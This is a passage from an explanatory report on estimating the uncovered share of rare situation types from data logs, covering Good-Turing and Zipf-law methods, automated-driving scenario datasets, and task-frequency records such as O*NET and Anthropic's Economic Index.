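Researchers have applied related methods to business records and, through the coupon-collector problem, to driving. In such settings, the assumptions behind the formulas matter more than the choice of formula.

The log has to come from the same source as the cases the system will handle. Cui (2026) stresses in *The Statistical Compass* that somebody has chosen the unit, the instrument and the rule for what to include before any analysis begins. Suppose the 10,000 cases are requests that staff typed into a form, but a fifth of the deployed system's cases will arrive by telephone and belong to types the log doesn't contain. The uncovered share is then about 34%, twice the estimate, and nobody could detect the error from the log. Sorting mistakes can also distort the estimate. If clerks give 1% of the cases labels that appear nowhere else, the 100 false single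 sightings raise the estimate by about one percentage point.

Cases that depend on one another cause a subtler problem. If customers always sent each request at least twice in a row, only the first and last types in the log could appear just once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be close to zero however many new types kept arriving. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) analyses a sequence of this kind, drawn from a very large number of types. If each type repeats two, three or four times with equal probability, the next case is new a third of the time, and a longer log doesn't correct the estimate.

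Pananjady and colleagues study a similar "sticky" sequence, in which each case usually repeats the one before. If each case has only a 10% chance of being a fresh draw and there are enough types, unseen types still account for at least three quarters of the probability, but the Good-Turing estimate averages at most 10%. They fix this by removing a whole window of neighbouring cases, instead of one case, before checking whether a type is new. The window has to be longer than the sequence's memory, which is the number of cases after which the past has little influence. Even with this fix, dependence makes the data less informative. If the memory lasts about 100 cases, a log of 10,000 is roughly as informative as 100 independent cases.

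A simpler precaution is to treat each day's cases, or each customer's, as one observation. Eriksson shows that several of the forecasting guarantees still hold if these groups are independent and limited in size, even when the cases within a group depend on one another. However, the possible error is larger, and Eriksson has no satisfactory way to calculate margins of error when the dependence is strong.

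The world may also change while the builder is collecting cases. Eriksson tried the forecasting methods on messages from a social network, once in their true order and once shuffled. Good performance on the shuffled messages did not carry over to the true order. Shuffling spreads any change over time evenly through the data, so a test on shuffled cases hides this problem. Eriksson suggests instead forecasting the second part of the log from the first and comparing the forecast with what happened. Passing this test shows that the past was stable, but a new product or regulation can still create types that did not exist when the log was made. Deployment itself can change the mix, for example if staff start sending harder requests once the assistant handles the easy ones.

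### A tail beyond the reach of any sample

Even if cases are independent and the world is stable, the log only shows as much of the tail as its length allows. In Shakespeare's works, 46% of distinct words appear only once, which would put s at about 2.2, while the most common English words follow an s close to 1. A forecaster who had read only a few pages would have had little evidence that the tail gets steeper for rarer words.

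Favaro and Naulet simulated such a bend with a distribution that has s = 2 up to a certain rank and s = 2.5 beyond it. They then forecast the number of new types in a batch 50 times as large as the sample. The forecast was good when the bend came early, because the sample already showed the steeper tail, and when it came very late, because the larger batch did not reach it either. The errors were large when the bend fell in between, because the sample showed only the first slope but the new cases depended on the second.

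A cut-off in the list of types is just as hard to see. If the Zipf law with s = 1.25 applies again but the list stops at a million types, a log of 10,000 cases would contain about 1,910 types, with 1,470 seen once. The ratio of 0.77 suggests an endless list with s = 1.3. The number of types seen twice hardly helps, since it would be about 176 with the cut-off and 169 without it, and it varies by about 13 by chance. The common types could distinguish the two lists only if the same law held exactly from the first rank to the last.

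If the list of situations ends, a builder who assumes it is endless would be too pessimistic. Reducing the uncovered share to a quarter would take about 140 times as many cases, but the power-law forecast would be about 420 times as many. If the tail instead became heavier beyond the sample, the forecast would be too optimistic.

In some cases, no realistic amount of data would be enough to tell how much is still uncovered. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (Perline and Perline, 2015) describes a monkey that hits keys at random, some more often than others, and ends a word whenever it hits the space bar. With 26 letters and at most four letters per word, there are 475,255 possible words. The frequencies of the 100,000 or so most common words follow a power law. The frequencies of rarer words depart from it, and the distribution as a whole is close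 to a lognormal, in which the logarithms of the frequencies form a bell curve.

Those first 100,000 words hold 97.4% of the probability, so they dominate any sample. Perline and Perline conclude that only an astronomically large sample would reveal the true shape, and that no feasible experiment could reveal it when words can have up to 140 letters. The hidden part of such a tail doesn't matter to a builder who wants 90% coverage, but one who wants 99% would have to cover some of it while relying on a forecast based on the wrong curve.

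Favaro and Naulet acknowledge that their own method has this limit. Because data can refute a power law but never confirm it with certainty, they recommend checking the forecast against outside knowledge of how the cases arise.

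## What do driving data show about rare situations?

Developers of automated vehicles have recorded many millions of miles of driving, but no one appears to have published a value of the exponent s based on counts of situation types, or a curve showing how many new types turn up as the miles increase. The published studies measure related quantities, and it takes some care to tell which of them bear on s.

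### How long it takes to meet a rare type

Test engineers need to know when they can stop collecting recordings. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of football stickers one must buy to complete the album. Each recorded scene is a sticker drawn at random, and each situation type is a space in the album. The method has four steps:

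1. Sort the recorded scenes into types and work out the frequency of each type.
2. Add one imaginary type that nobody has seen yet, with a small frequency p, and scale down the other frequencies so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenes at random until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations.

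If the real log is longer than this and no new type has appeared, Hauer and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that no missing type has a frequency of p or more.

The chance of missing a type with frequency p in n independent draws is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3, so the number of draws needed for 95% confidence is often close to 3/p. For 99% confidence, it is 4.6/p. With p at 1 in 1,000, the simulations for lists of 6, 15 and 45 known types gave 3,063, 2,991 and 3,001 draws. The length of the list made almost no difference because the known types were all more common than the imaginary one and usually appeared long before it.

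The requirement rose to 46,007 draws for a fourth list, in which half of the 30 types were rarer than the imaginary type, with frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000. When k types share the lowest frequency p, the number of draws needed is about ln(20k)/p, so five types at 1 in 10,000 would need about 46,000.

Two results look wrong. For p at 1 in 100,000, the formula gives 300,000 draws, which matches two of the lists, but the other two needed about 333,000. The higher figure would fit a p of 0.000009, so the simulation may have used a slightly different value.

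Hauer and colleagues made up three of the four lists and warn that these could be far from reality. The other list, which has six types, comes from American road data, but its compilers had chosen the types by hand, so a seventh could not have appeared.

One of the invented lists, which has 45 types and represents a log of 50,000 motorway scenes, shows how an engineer would use the method. Ruling out a missing type that occurs once in 10,000 scenes, with 99% confidence, takes 46,561 scenes, so the engineer can stop collecting. The engineer would need to collect more to rule out a type that occurs once in 100,000 scenes, which takes about 513,000.

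With a heavy tail, the engineer could never stop collecting scenes. If a type has appeared once in a log of R scenes, its estimated frequency is 1/R, so the method requires at least 3R scenes. A log can therefore meet the requirement only if every known type has appeared at least three times. Under a Zipf law with s = 1.5, about two thirds of the types in a log have appeared only once, however long the log is.

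The test would return "incomplete" at very different levels of coverage. By the growth law for random collection, a log of 30,000 scenes leaves 3% of cases uncovered if s = 1.5 and 44% if s = 1.1. The method suits a short, closed list of types, such as the basic manoeuvres on a motorway.

The method also assumes that the scenes are independent and come from the roads where the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues point out that more recordings from the flatlands are unlikely to show what happens in the mountains.

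### What happens when the categories get finer

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real traffic in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They cut highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, into three-second scenes. Each scene contains the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight neighbours.

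A neural network then sorted the scenes. It was trained to match each scene to one entry in a fixed-size catalogue and reconstruct the scene from that entry alone. Scenes matched to the same entry form a category. Roßberg and colleagues trained three versions, with 64, 128 and 256 entries, and the largest used 253 of its entries. The table gives the number of scenes needed for 95% confidence, with the 3/p rule for comparison.

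| Categories | Imaginary type at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| 3/p rule | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

In the first column, doubling the number of categories from 64 to 128 makes the requirement almost eight times as large. Roßberg and colleagues explain that a finer division produces more rare categories, which take longer to collect.

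The increase may come from a single scene. The frequencies are based on 9,841 training scenes, so a category with only one scene has a frequency of about 1 in 10,000. It takes about 3 × 9,841, or 29,500, draws to see that category again with 95% confidence, which is close to the figure for 128 categories. The figure for 253 categories is close to the number of draws two such categories would require. The effect disappears in the last column because the imaginary type is about ten times rarer than anything in the catalogue.

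The rarest types determine the requirement, so a longer list matters only if it adds types rarer than the imaginary one. Roßberg and colleagues say that their result contradicts Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of types doesn't matter, but both results follow from this rule.

Whether the 9,841 scenes are enough depends on how finely they are categorized. If the imaginary type has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, they are more than enough with 64 categories but less than a third of what is needed with 128.

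The finer division is useful only if the new categories call for different responses, and there is little evidence on whether they do. With more categories, the network reconstructed unfamiliar scenes more accurately, so the scenes within each category were more alike. But its predictions of whether the vehicle would keep its lane, move left or move right did not improve, and about 86% to 87% were correct for all three catalogues. Roßberg and colleagues suspect that this measure is too crude, and they have no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

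The category frequencies can't be used to estimate s for the road. Roßberg and colleagues selected the scenes so that lane keeping, moves to the left and moves to the right were about equally common, whereas vehicles on a motorway keep their lane most of the time. The training procedure also evens out the frequencies by shifting rarely used entries towards the data so that they get used more. Because the network matches every scene to the nearest existing entry, it would put even a completely new situation in an old category. The required numbers are also approximate, since the full calculation would have needed trillions of simulations and Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000.

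### What coverage means in driving research

Other researchers write the catalogue themselves. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) describes features such as oncoming traffic or an unprotected left turn as logical formulas, which a program can check against a recording. A tree records which features can occur together; overtaking, for example, requires more than one lane. The program can then list every possible class and count how many occur in the recordings. In one small example, the recordings contain one of eight possible classes, so the coverage is one eighth.

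*AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a driving-simulation challenge, uses a similar grid. It classifies clips by the car's forward motion, its sideways motion and the moving objects around it, which gives 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 cells. The team used the grid to find cells with few clips and added clips to them from a larger pool.

These schemes weight every class equally, however often it comes up on the road. If seven of eight classes are missing, those seven could make up most of the driving or almost none of it. The share of classes filled is therefore a poor measure of coverage weighted by frequency.

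de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose four measures and test them on highD, which contains more than 40,000 km of driving. They define ten categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle", where the ego vehicle is the one whose situation is being described. They also define 18 tags for details such as a truck nearby or a vehicle in the next lane.

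The first measure looks at all 180 combinations of a category and a tag, and asks how close each one comes to a target number of examples. With a target of ten, coverage is 100%, since even the rarest combination occurs 12 times. With higher targets, it falls. The other three measures look for gaps in the catalogue:

- Time-based coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one of the ten categories.
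- Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant vehicles, such as those within a certain distance, that play a main part in some scenario.
- The last measure also checks whether those vehicles play a part for the whole time that they are relevant.

Time-based coverage, the closest measure to coverage weighted by frequency, was about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the moments, there were no other vehicles or they matched none of the ten descriptions. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise time-based coverage to 100%.

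A weakness of the measure is that 100% is easy to reach. De Gelder and colleagues note that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also cover every moment but miss important details. A high figure is informative only if each category is narrow enough for one response to handle everything in it.

### What share of driving is hard?

A company can search its driving logs for the difficult parts instead of sorting all driving into types. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which operates robotaxis, did this to build a public dataset of 4,021 short driving segments. Waymo combined fixed rules with AI models that interpret images. The rules used labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the logs, such as the positions and paths of other road users.

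Xu and colleagues ran the search on a recent set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles. It selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the selection, which leaves roughly 0.03% of the total, or one mile in 3,000.

This is an estimate of how much driving is hard by Waymo's criteria. The reviewers saw only scenes the automated search had selected, so they could remove false alarms but couldn't find difficult scenes it had missed. The share is also measured in miles, which gives slow, awkward manoeuvres less weight than a share of time would.

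The figure also does not directly measure s. Suppose the rarest types of situation did make up exactly 0.03% of cases. Under a Zipf law with an endless list of types, these would be all the types after roughly the 2,000th if s = 2, but all those after roughly the 6.5 millionth if s = 1.5. A builder who wanted to cover the rest would face very different amounts of work. Distinguishing between the two values of s would require dividing the hard miles into types and counting how often each occurs.

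The dataset sorts its segments into 11 groups, including construction, cyclists, special vehicles and "foreign object debris", which covers animals and furniture on the road. These groups are too broad to serve as situation types. One is labeled "others", and another includes both a sofa and a deer in the road, which call for different responses.

Xu and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate how rare the scenes in several datasets were, from 0 to 100. The Waymo scenes scored highest, with the top tenth averaging about 93. But the researchers told the model to consider complexity and risk as well, so the score is a judgement of how unusual and demanding a scene looks, not a measured frequency.

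Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, come closer to using ranks. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-western Germany. They picked some kinds of scene directly, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. For others, they ranked the conditions and manoeuvres in an older dataset, nuScenes, by frequency. They counted the most common ones, up to 80% of the total, as normal and the rest as the tail.

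Daytime scenes make up about 88% of nuScenes, so night driving, at about 12%, falls in the tail. That is some 400 times the share of driving that Waymo's method identified as hard. Almost any dataset has a tail under the 80% rule, whatever the value of s, because the rule defines the tail as everything beyond a fixed share. Wagner and colleagues use the ranking only to choose scenes and report no exponent.

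Their tests also showed that in rare situations, a model's planned path often doesn't match the actions in its description. Ten AI models generated a description of the actions to take in each scene, then a path. In one example, the description called for slowing down and steering left because the lane was closed ahead, but the path continued straight at the same speed. Depending on the model, at least one described action differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenes.

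For eight of the ten models, the plans improved when a simple vehicle simulation carried out the actions the model had described. The two exceptions were the best planners, whose paths were usually better than their descriptions. A model that can describe the right response to a rare situation may still fail to carry it out, so counting a type of situation as covered requires testing what the vehicle would do.

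### Why rare events teach so little

Waymo's filtering also has a statistical justification. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that a learning system gets very little useful information from rare dangerous events when they are mixed into ordinary driving.

Training adjusts a neural network in many small steps, each of which averages the changes computed from a batch of examples. Suppose that only a share ρ of the examples is critical, such as near misses, and that the changes from ordinary examples cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then add noise to the average without affecting its expected value.

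Liu and Feng compare two ways of averaging over a batch of n examples. One uses every change. The other sets the changes from ordinary examples to zero. Let X be the change from one random example and μ its mean, which is the direction in which the network should move. Both averages have the same expected value, μ. If critical and ordinary changes have the same average squared size, the variances are

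using all examples: (E[X²] − μ²) / n

using critical examples only: (ρ E[X²] − μ²) / n

The variance of the estimated direction is at least 1/ρ times as large when training on all examples as when training only on critical ones, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are critical. If one example in a million is critical, training on all examples needs at least a million times as many to estimate the direction equally well. A batch of 10,000 examples would have about a 1% chance of containing a critical one.

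Hard miles make up about 0.03% of Waymo's total, so the factor would be around 3,000. This assumes that the other miles contribute only noise, which can't be quite right, since a car also has to learn ordinary driving.

Liu and Feng consider the assumption about the size of the changes most plausible early in training, when the network's starting values are random. Once the network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should produce smaller changes and therefore less noise. In the experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network learned the rarer task sooner than its frequency suggested, which also indicates that the penalty can be much milder than the theorem implies.

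He, Fan and colleagues (2025) overstate the result in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* when they write that the variance grows exponentially with rarity. In the theorem, the variance grows in inverse proportion to the share of critical events, so making those events ten times rarer makes the variance at least ten times as large.

In the coverage arithmetic for random collection, a type of situation counts as covered once it has appeared in the log. But if Liu and Feng are right, the system may learn almost nothing from a single appearance among millions of ordinary scenes unless somebody picks it out.

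Picking out the informative data is difficult. Liu and Feng explain that the system needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can compare success with failure. Even in a recording of a crash, much of the driving beforehand may be uninformative.

### A power law for the size of deviations

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a power law for how far vehicles depart from their expected behaviour, not for types of situation. A neural network predicts a vehicle's next acceleration from its recent movements, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. The deviation x is the gap between the actual and predicted acceleration, measured in these standard deviations.

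Let δ be the share of moments with a deviation larger than x in either direction. Chen and colleagues find that

x = a(δ^k − 1)

where a is positive and k is negative. Solving for δ gives δ = (1 + x/a)^(1/k). For large x, this falls as a power law with exponent 1/|k|, so a k further below zero means a heavier tail. Subtracting 1 in the first formula makes δ equal 1 when x is zero, as it must.

Chen and colleagues tested the curve on nine sets of recordings of automated vehicles and nine of human drivers, from the United States, Europe and China. It fit well, with an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit.

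The word "uniform" in the paper's title applies more to the shape of the formula than to its parameters, which vary a great deal. The value of k for acceleration and braking runs from −0.015 to −0.809, which means tail exponents from about 67 down to 1.2. With an exponent near 67, the curve is practically an exponential, which has no heavy tail. Even across the six motorway locations in highD, the exponent ranges from about 1.7 to 4.7.

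Chen and colleagues also compare the curve with a Gaussian, or bell curve, which simulators often use. On average, the Gaussian underestimated the frequency of deviations larger than five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000. Part of this gap may exist because the network predicted standard deviations that were too small. For the Waymo recordings, the fitted curve puts about 3% of moments beyond five standard deviations and implies that the true spread is about twice the predicted one. A Gaussian with this wider spread would put 1.6% of moments beyond the same limit, about half the fitted share.

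Chen and colleagues report that traffic simulations using their law produce realistic crash rates, so the law may be useful for estimating risk. But it can't be converted into s, because deviations of different sizes, such as braking gently and braking hard behind the same lorry, may belong to one situation type.

### The closest thing to a count of situation types

The ten motorway categories of de Gelder and colleagues come closest to a list of situation types with their frequencies. The researchers treated each vehicle in highD as the ego vehicle in turn and used a program to identify about 237,000 scenarios.

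| Rank | Situation | Scenarios found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle ahead cruises | 102,308 | 43.1% |
| 2 | Another vehicle overtakes the ego vehicle | 40,307 | 17.0% |
| 3 | Ego vehicle overtakes another vehicle | 38,147 | 16.1% |
| 4 | Vehicle ahead accelerates | 22,296 | 9.4% |
| 5 | Vehicle ahead slows down | 20,351 | 8.6% |
| 6 | Ego vehicle approaches a slower vehicle | 5,052 | 2.1% |
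| 7 | Vehicle ahead leaves the lane | 3,069 | 1.3% |
| 8 | Another vehicle cuts in | 2,992 | 1.3% |
| 9 | Ego vehicle changes lane with a vehicle behind | 2,156 | 0.9% |
| 10 | Ego vehicle merges into an occupied lane | 819 | 0.3% |

The counts don't follow a single power law. They fall with an exponent of about 1.0 between the first and fifth ranks, and about 4.6 between the fifth and tenth. The researchers chose to use ten categories and expect a real application to need many more, so the counts don't show that rare situations on motorways hardly matter. The categories can also overlap in time, for example when the vehicle ahead slows down while another overtakes, so a category's share of the counts isn't its share of driving.

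The Good-Turing estimate also fails when the list of categories is closed. The rarest category appears 819 times and none appears just once, so the estimated uncovered share is zero. Yet a quarter of the recorded moments fit none of the ten categories. A catalogue can reveal a tail only if it allows new types for scenes that fit none of the old ones.

A 2020 workshop paper by Hartjen and colleagues on saturation effects in recorded manoeuvres takes a more open approach. According to de Gelder and colleagues, it counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres by vehicles in a recording. De Gelder and colleagues object that nobody knows how many sequences are possible, so the count can't show what percentage of them has been recorded. But estimating s doesn't require that total. If the number of distinct sequences grows as a power of the number of cases, that power is 1/s. This estimate would describe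 sequences of manoeuvres, though, and one response might handle many of them.

Unpublished data may already contain a better answer. Hauer and colleagues say that manufacturers and suppliers usually have databases of real drives, which record how often each scenario type occurs in various places and driving tasks. If a company published these frequencies, along with its rule for separating types and the number of types seen only once, others could make a first estimate of s for the road.

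## What is known about the distribution of workplace tasks?

Office work leaves more written records than driving does, but no public source appears to count its situation types. The nearest substitutes count other things:

| Record | What it counts | What it can reveal about s |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational task lists | One-sentence task descriptions, with workers' estimates of how often they do each task | A rough order of common tasks, but nothing about the tail |
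| Records of AI use | Conversations matched to those descriptions | An exponent for what people bring to AI |
| Business process logs | Sequences of steps in real cases | An exponent for sequences, including those that occurred only once |

### Lists of tasks by occupation

The US Department of Labor maintains the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET (2024), a database that describes more than 900 occupations. Its main source is a survey that samples workplaces and then workers within them (*Supporting Statement B*). For some occupations, experts answer instead. The survey runs continuously, so some ratings are older than others. The release notes for the August 2026 version list new task ratings for 205 occupations.

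That version contains 18,838 task statements, about 20 per occupation. Each statement in the *Task Statements* file belongs to exactly one occupation. A statement is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3, and "supplemental" otherwise.

The O*NET questionnaire also asks how often people in the occupation perform each task, such as meeting regularly with parents to discuss their children's activities and development. Respondents choose one of seven answers, from "once per year or less" to "hourly or more often". *Task Ratings*, another file in the database, contains the results for 911 occupations.

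These answers are too coarse for estimating s. If an occupation has 20 tasks that follow a Zipf law with s = 1, and a worker does the most common one 2,000 times a year, or about once an hour, the twentieth task would come up 100 times a year. The 12 rarest tasks would fall between once a week and once a day, and the questionnaire has only one answer for that range. The lowest answer, "once per year or less", covers both a task that comes up every January and one that comes up once in a career.

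An analyst could still combine the answers with the number of workers in each occupation and rank the tasks in all 18,838 statements by how often Americans perform them. But the exponent of that ranking would partly reflect which duties the list's writers chose to list separately.

Each task statement also covers many types of situation. Another sample task in the questionnaire is to instruct and assist children in developing health and personal habits, "such as eating, resting, and toilet behavior". This includes both a child who refuses to nap and a child with a nut allergy, who need different responses. The list can also divide work too finely. Because each statement belongs to one occupation, a skill that many occupations share can appear in many statements.

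### What a benchmark of professional tasks covers

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark that tests AI on office work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks are based on work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The benchmark covers most of the activities that US labour statistics list for these occupations.

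This measure, like the grids that driving researchers fill with recordings, gives the share of catalogued activities that are covered, regardless of how common each activity is. The benchmark's average score would measure coverage weighted by frequency only if each kind of task appeared in the benchmark in proportion to how often it comes up at work.

OpenAI has published part of GDPval, a set of 220 tasks that averages five per occupation. Five tasks can show whether a model produces work of professional quality, but not how much of the job consists of rare cases. Professionals choosing representative tasks also have a reason to leave out rare requests.

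### The tasks people bring to AI

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes counts that come closer to a ranking of tasks by frequency. For its *Economic Index* of September 2025, Anthropic used an automated system to match a million conversations from the consumer service Claude.ai to task statements from O*NET. The system did the same for a million records from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

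The company has repeated the exercise since. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, and Anthropic (2026), in *Learning curves*, report how much of all use the ten most common tasks make up:

| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | – |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

In November 2025, the most common task was modifying software to correct errors. It made up 6% of conversations on Claude.ai and 10% of API records.

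According to Anthropic, part of the February drop on Claude.ai came from programming that moved to Claude Code, a tool that works through the API. Another part came from a change in what people used Claude.ai for, as the share of coursework fell seven percentage points, to 12%, and personal use rose by the same amount, to 42%. The drop therefore does not mean that work became more varied. The system also matches personal conversations to occupational tasks, so a question about repairing one's own house can count as the work of a paid trade.

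The results also depend on how the software divides the work. Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller calls, which the system labels as different tasks. An API record is a single request with its response, so a long job may contribute dozens of records, whereas a Claude.ai record is a whole conversation. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session producing one contained a single human prompt. Counting requests would give the conversation 13 times the weight of the Claude Code session.

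The choice of categories affects how concentrated tasks appear just as much. In the API sample of August 2025, computing and mathematical occupations alone accounted for 44% of records. Anthropic also used Claude to group the records by kind of request, and the ten largest groups at the broadest level made up about 44% of records, compared with 28% for the ten most common task statements.

### Two values of s from the same records

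The September 2025 report includes a chart from which one can work out s. It plots the logarithm of each task's rank against the logarithm of its share of use. Under Zipf's law, the share of the k-th task is C/k^s, so

ln k = (ln C − ln share) / s

and the points lie on a line with slope −1/s. Anthropic found slopes of −1.13 for Claude.ai and −1.11 for the API, which give s ≈ 0.88 and s ≈ 0.90. It would be easy to read 1.13 as the exponent itself and conclude that s is above 1.

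The chart includes only tasks with at least 0.1% of use. On the fitted line for Claude.ai, roughly the top 170 tasks meet that threshold. Even among these, the line fits the most common tasks poorly. It implies that the top ten make up 31% of use, but they actually made up 23%.

Further down the list, the shares fall faster than the line predicts. Anthropic reports that the least common 80% of tasks made up 12.7% of use on Claude.ai and 10.5% on the API. Comparing these figures with a Zipf law requires assuming a length for the August list. About 3,000 tasks is a plausible length, since Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 covered more than 3,000 different tasks. With s = 0.88 throughout a list of that length, the least common 80% would make up about 27% of use. Matching the reported 12.7% for Claude.ai requires an s of about 1.1.

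The same records therefore give an s below 1 for the common tasks and above 1 for the whole list. A single exponent fits them poorly, as it did for the words in Shakespeare's works. The difference matters little on a list this short. Covering 90% of use takes about 840 task statements if s = 1.1 and about 1,700 if s = 0.88.

At $1,000 per scenario, 840 scenarios would cost $840,000, which is very little for a company that buys tens of thousands of tasks a month. But the total is that low only if "modifying software to correct errors" counts as one situation type. Fixing a missing bracket takes different skills from fixing a fault that appears only when two programs write to the same file. If that statement covered just 100 equally common types, each would account for about 0.06% of use on Claude.ai, too little to appear in the chart.

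The published data can't show what happens further down the tail because Anthropic removes small groups to protect users' privacy. According to a note in Anthropic's September report, a group needs at least 15 conversations and five user accounts to be included. Request clusters, which could divide tasks more finely than the task statements do, need at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. The Good-Turing estimate and the estimate of s described earlier both rely on the number of types that occur exactly once, all of which the privacy rule removes. Anthropic could calculate that number internally and publish it without revealing anything about an individual conversation.

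The February 2026 sample contained few tasks that had not appeared in an earlier sample. This is weak evidence that the tail is nearly exhausted, because the system matches each task to a list of statements written in advance. Even a problem that no one has had before gets the closest existing description, so few tasks are likely to appear new. The ten fixed categories of motorway driving hid new situations in the same way.

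### Why AI use is a poor guide to work

People bring only some of their work to an AI model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that computing and mathematical occupations accounted for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of US employment. Management accounted for 4% of sessions and 7% of employment.

A task can be rare in the records because it seldom comes up, or because AI is unsuited to it. Anthropic gives the example of negotiating circus contracts, which comes up much less often than debugging software. Other tasks may be common at work but missing from the records only because the model can't handle the reasoning, the company can't give it the necessary data, or a regulator has not approved its use.

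Access to information is one such obstacle. To restructure part of a program, Claude needs the code, which is usually in one place. To plan a sale to an important customer, it may need information that the people who deal with that customer have never written down. The first task would therefore appear much more often in the records than the second, even if a company did both equally often.

These obstacles probably make AI use more concentrated than work. If they are unrelated to how common a task is, they push AI use towards zero for some tasks and leave it unchanged for others, which makes use more unequal across tasks. Work would then have a heavier tail than recorded AI use. AI use could instead be less concentrated than work if people turned to AI mainly for unfamiliar tasks, because the records would miss routine work they could do unaided.

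*Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of 207,049 research sessions, which allows a direct comparison of AI use and working time in one profession. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, but only an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Session shares thus overstate the time spent on data analysis moderately on Claude and greatly on Claude Code, though sessions and hours are different units. Data analysis is also one of the most common research activities, so the comparison provides no information about rare ones.

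Records of AI use can also miss seasonal work. According to Anthropic, conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the Index each relied on about a week of data. A one-week sample from early August would rank tax work lower than a full year of data would, and it could miss a task that a company does only when closing its accounts in January.

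Researchers sometimes use the task lists to estimate how much of a job AI can do, but these estimates have the same problem of counting every task equally. In its March report, Anthropic says that about 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed with Claude. A job with 20 listed tasks passes this threshold once five of them appear in the records, whether those five take up the whole day or come up once a year.

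Anthropic's January report includes a measure that weights each task by its importance to the job and by Claude's success rate. Including success makes the measure more realistic than a count of tasks that somebody has tried. But importance is a poor substitute for frequency, since some important tasks, such as evacuating a building, are rare. Measuring coverage would require replacing the importance ratings with frequencies, and even then the measure would treat each task statement as a single situation type.

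### Which cases are worth automating?

Researchers who study business processes had plotted the frequency of common and rare cases before language models became office tools. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst et al., 2018) ranks types of case by frequency, grouping cases into one type when they are similar enough to handle in the same way. This grouping is close to the definition of a situation type.

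Van der Aalst et al. divide the curve into three parts. At the common end, many cases follow the same structured process, so a company can afford to build conventional automation for them. In the middle, the work is repetitive but too infrequent to justify that expense. They see a role here for robotic process automation, in which software operates existing programs through their screens, as a person would. The rare cases at the far end need individual treatment, and people continue to handle them.

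Suppose that, in the imagined company with 45,000 requests a year, conventional automation pays off for types with at least 600 requests a year, and software robots for types with at least 60. Conventional automation would cover the ten most common types, which make up 39% of requests. Software robots would cover the next 90 types and raise the total to 69%. People would still handle the other 900 types, which make up 31% of requests.

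The curve in the 2018 paper is a sketch without measured values. It relies on the rule of thumb that 20% of the types account for 80% of the cases. That rule doesn't determine s, because s also depends on the number of types. Under the rule, s is about 1 for 1,000 types and about 0.9 for a million. Finding the actual value requires records of cases.

### Cases and variants in process logs

Many companies already have step-by-step records of their work, because the software that handles claims, orders or patients stores each step with a time and a case number. Analysts call this record an *event log*. A *case* is one claim or one patient's stay from beginning to end, and a *variant* is a sequence of steps that one or more cases followed.

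*Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (2021) contains a small example log with 66 cases and six variants. Each letter stands for one step:

| Variant | Cases |
|---|---|
| abcf | 20 |
| adef | 20 |
| adeef | 10 |
| adefabcfadef | 10 |
| abbbcf | 5 |
| addef | 1 |

Unlike the AI records, this table shows how many sequences occurred exactly once. Only one did, so the Good-Turing estimate of the share of future cases with a new sequence is 1/66, or about 1.5%. Six distinct sequences are far too few to estimate s, but a log with thousands would allow it, using the ratio of sequences seen once to all distinct sequences seen.

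The estimate requires the log to be like a random sample. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2020) argues that any event log can be treated as a set of random draws from a true process that gives each sequence a certain probability. The paper then proposes ways to draw smaller samples from a log and measure how well they represent it. Even when a sample closely resembles the log, the log may be a poor guide to the process, for example if it covers only a quiet year.

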